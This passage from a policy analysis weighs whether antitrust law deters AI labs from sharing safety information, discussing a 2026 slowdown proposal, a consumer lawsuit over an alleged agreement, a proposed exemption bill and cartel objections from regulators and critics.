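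Legal uncertainty may hurt small companies more. A start-up may have no antitrust lawyer on staff, and no start-up belongs to the Forum, so start-ups cannot rely on the rules that larger firms have agreed on. The uncertainty could therefore slow the spread of safety information to the firms that need it most, even if the largest labs have adapted to it.

Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. It might, but labs also regard unreleased models as valuable secrets, and letting a rival examine one would reveal a lab's progress even if antitrust law allowed the test.

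Most of the other evidence is statements by the labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have asked for government action for years. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down, and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". These requests are evidence of sincere concern about the law, but companies rarely turn down legal protection and lose little by asking for it. The July bill has a similar weakness as evidence, because its supporters include Google and several organisations that campaign for AI safety, according to Senator Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

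OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Amodei's proposal but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". The company's policy chief soon confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking for an exemption.

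According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on no leaked documents. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement through essays, social media posts and interviews, and that it was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

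The case shows that the labs' fear of private lawsuits was realistic, but not that they broke the law, since anyone can file a complaint. A lawyer who reads the complaint may now advise a lab to say nothing about antitrust in public, even when asking the government for help. However, the plaintiffs are challenging an alleged slowdown, not an exchange of jailbreaks or safety methods.

### The evidence that other barriers matter more

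Labs already share a good deal under current law. Forum members exchange collections of jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Their lawyers would have stopped both if antitrust law were an absolute barrier. But Forum members had to spend a year on their agreement, so the law may have delayed their exchange.

Antitrust law is an even weaker explanation for why labs keep research to themselves, because a lab can publish a safety technique without making any agreement with a competitor. Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers, for example, seems meant to protect its lead, and an antitrust exemption would not change that motive. An ordinary licence for a single safety technique is also usually lawful, so labs could already sell one another their methods if they wanted to.

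Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly blames competition, writing that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse. Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, but calls fear of antitrust "a central factor". Both barriers could affect the same decision. A manager who sees little benefit in helping a rival may gladly accept a lawyer's advice against it, and may sincerely remember that advice as the reason for not helping.

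If the economic models are right that lower legal costs mostly increase exchanges of modest value, an antitrust exemption should lead firms to share more warnings, test results and simple safeguards. It would do much less to encourage them to share training methods that give them a commercial advantage.

### The danger of a cartel

Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that labs would use it to protect themselves from competition. FTC chair Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and argued that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI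 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported a similar complaint from the administration.

People with quite different politics also criticised the labs' request. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Writing in the Washington Monthly, a liberal magazine, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, even though the Chamber represents business. Many of them preferred guidance, which the agencies can easily change if it works badly.

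These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against sharing. A joint delay could let the leading labs keep selling old models at high prices, while exchanging jailbreaks gives them little chance to do that. The July bill covers both, which makes it harder to pass and exposes the less controversial sharing provisions to criticism of the delays. Congress could first protect the sharing of warnings and safeguards, with the 2015 law's limits on customer lists and future plans, and then debate joint delays. Labs would still need some other permission to discuss which accounts to block.

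Labs can also take precautions without one another's agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a section on voluntary actions by Anthropic. Steps that a company takes alone raise little antitrust risk, although it may lose customers if its rivals do not follow.

An exemption for sharing would also help to show how much antitrust law deters it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies then shared many more warnings and discussed countermeasures to distillation, fear of antitrust law was probably a large part of the problem, but rivalry would be the better explanation if they kept withholding methods they could safely share.
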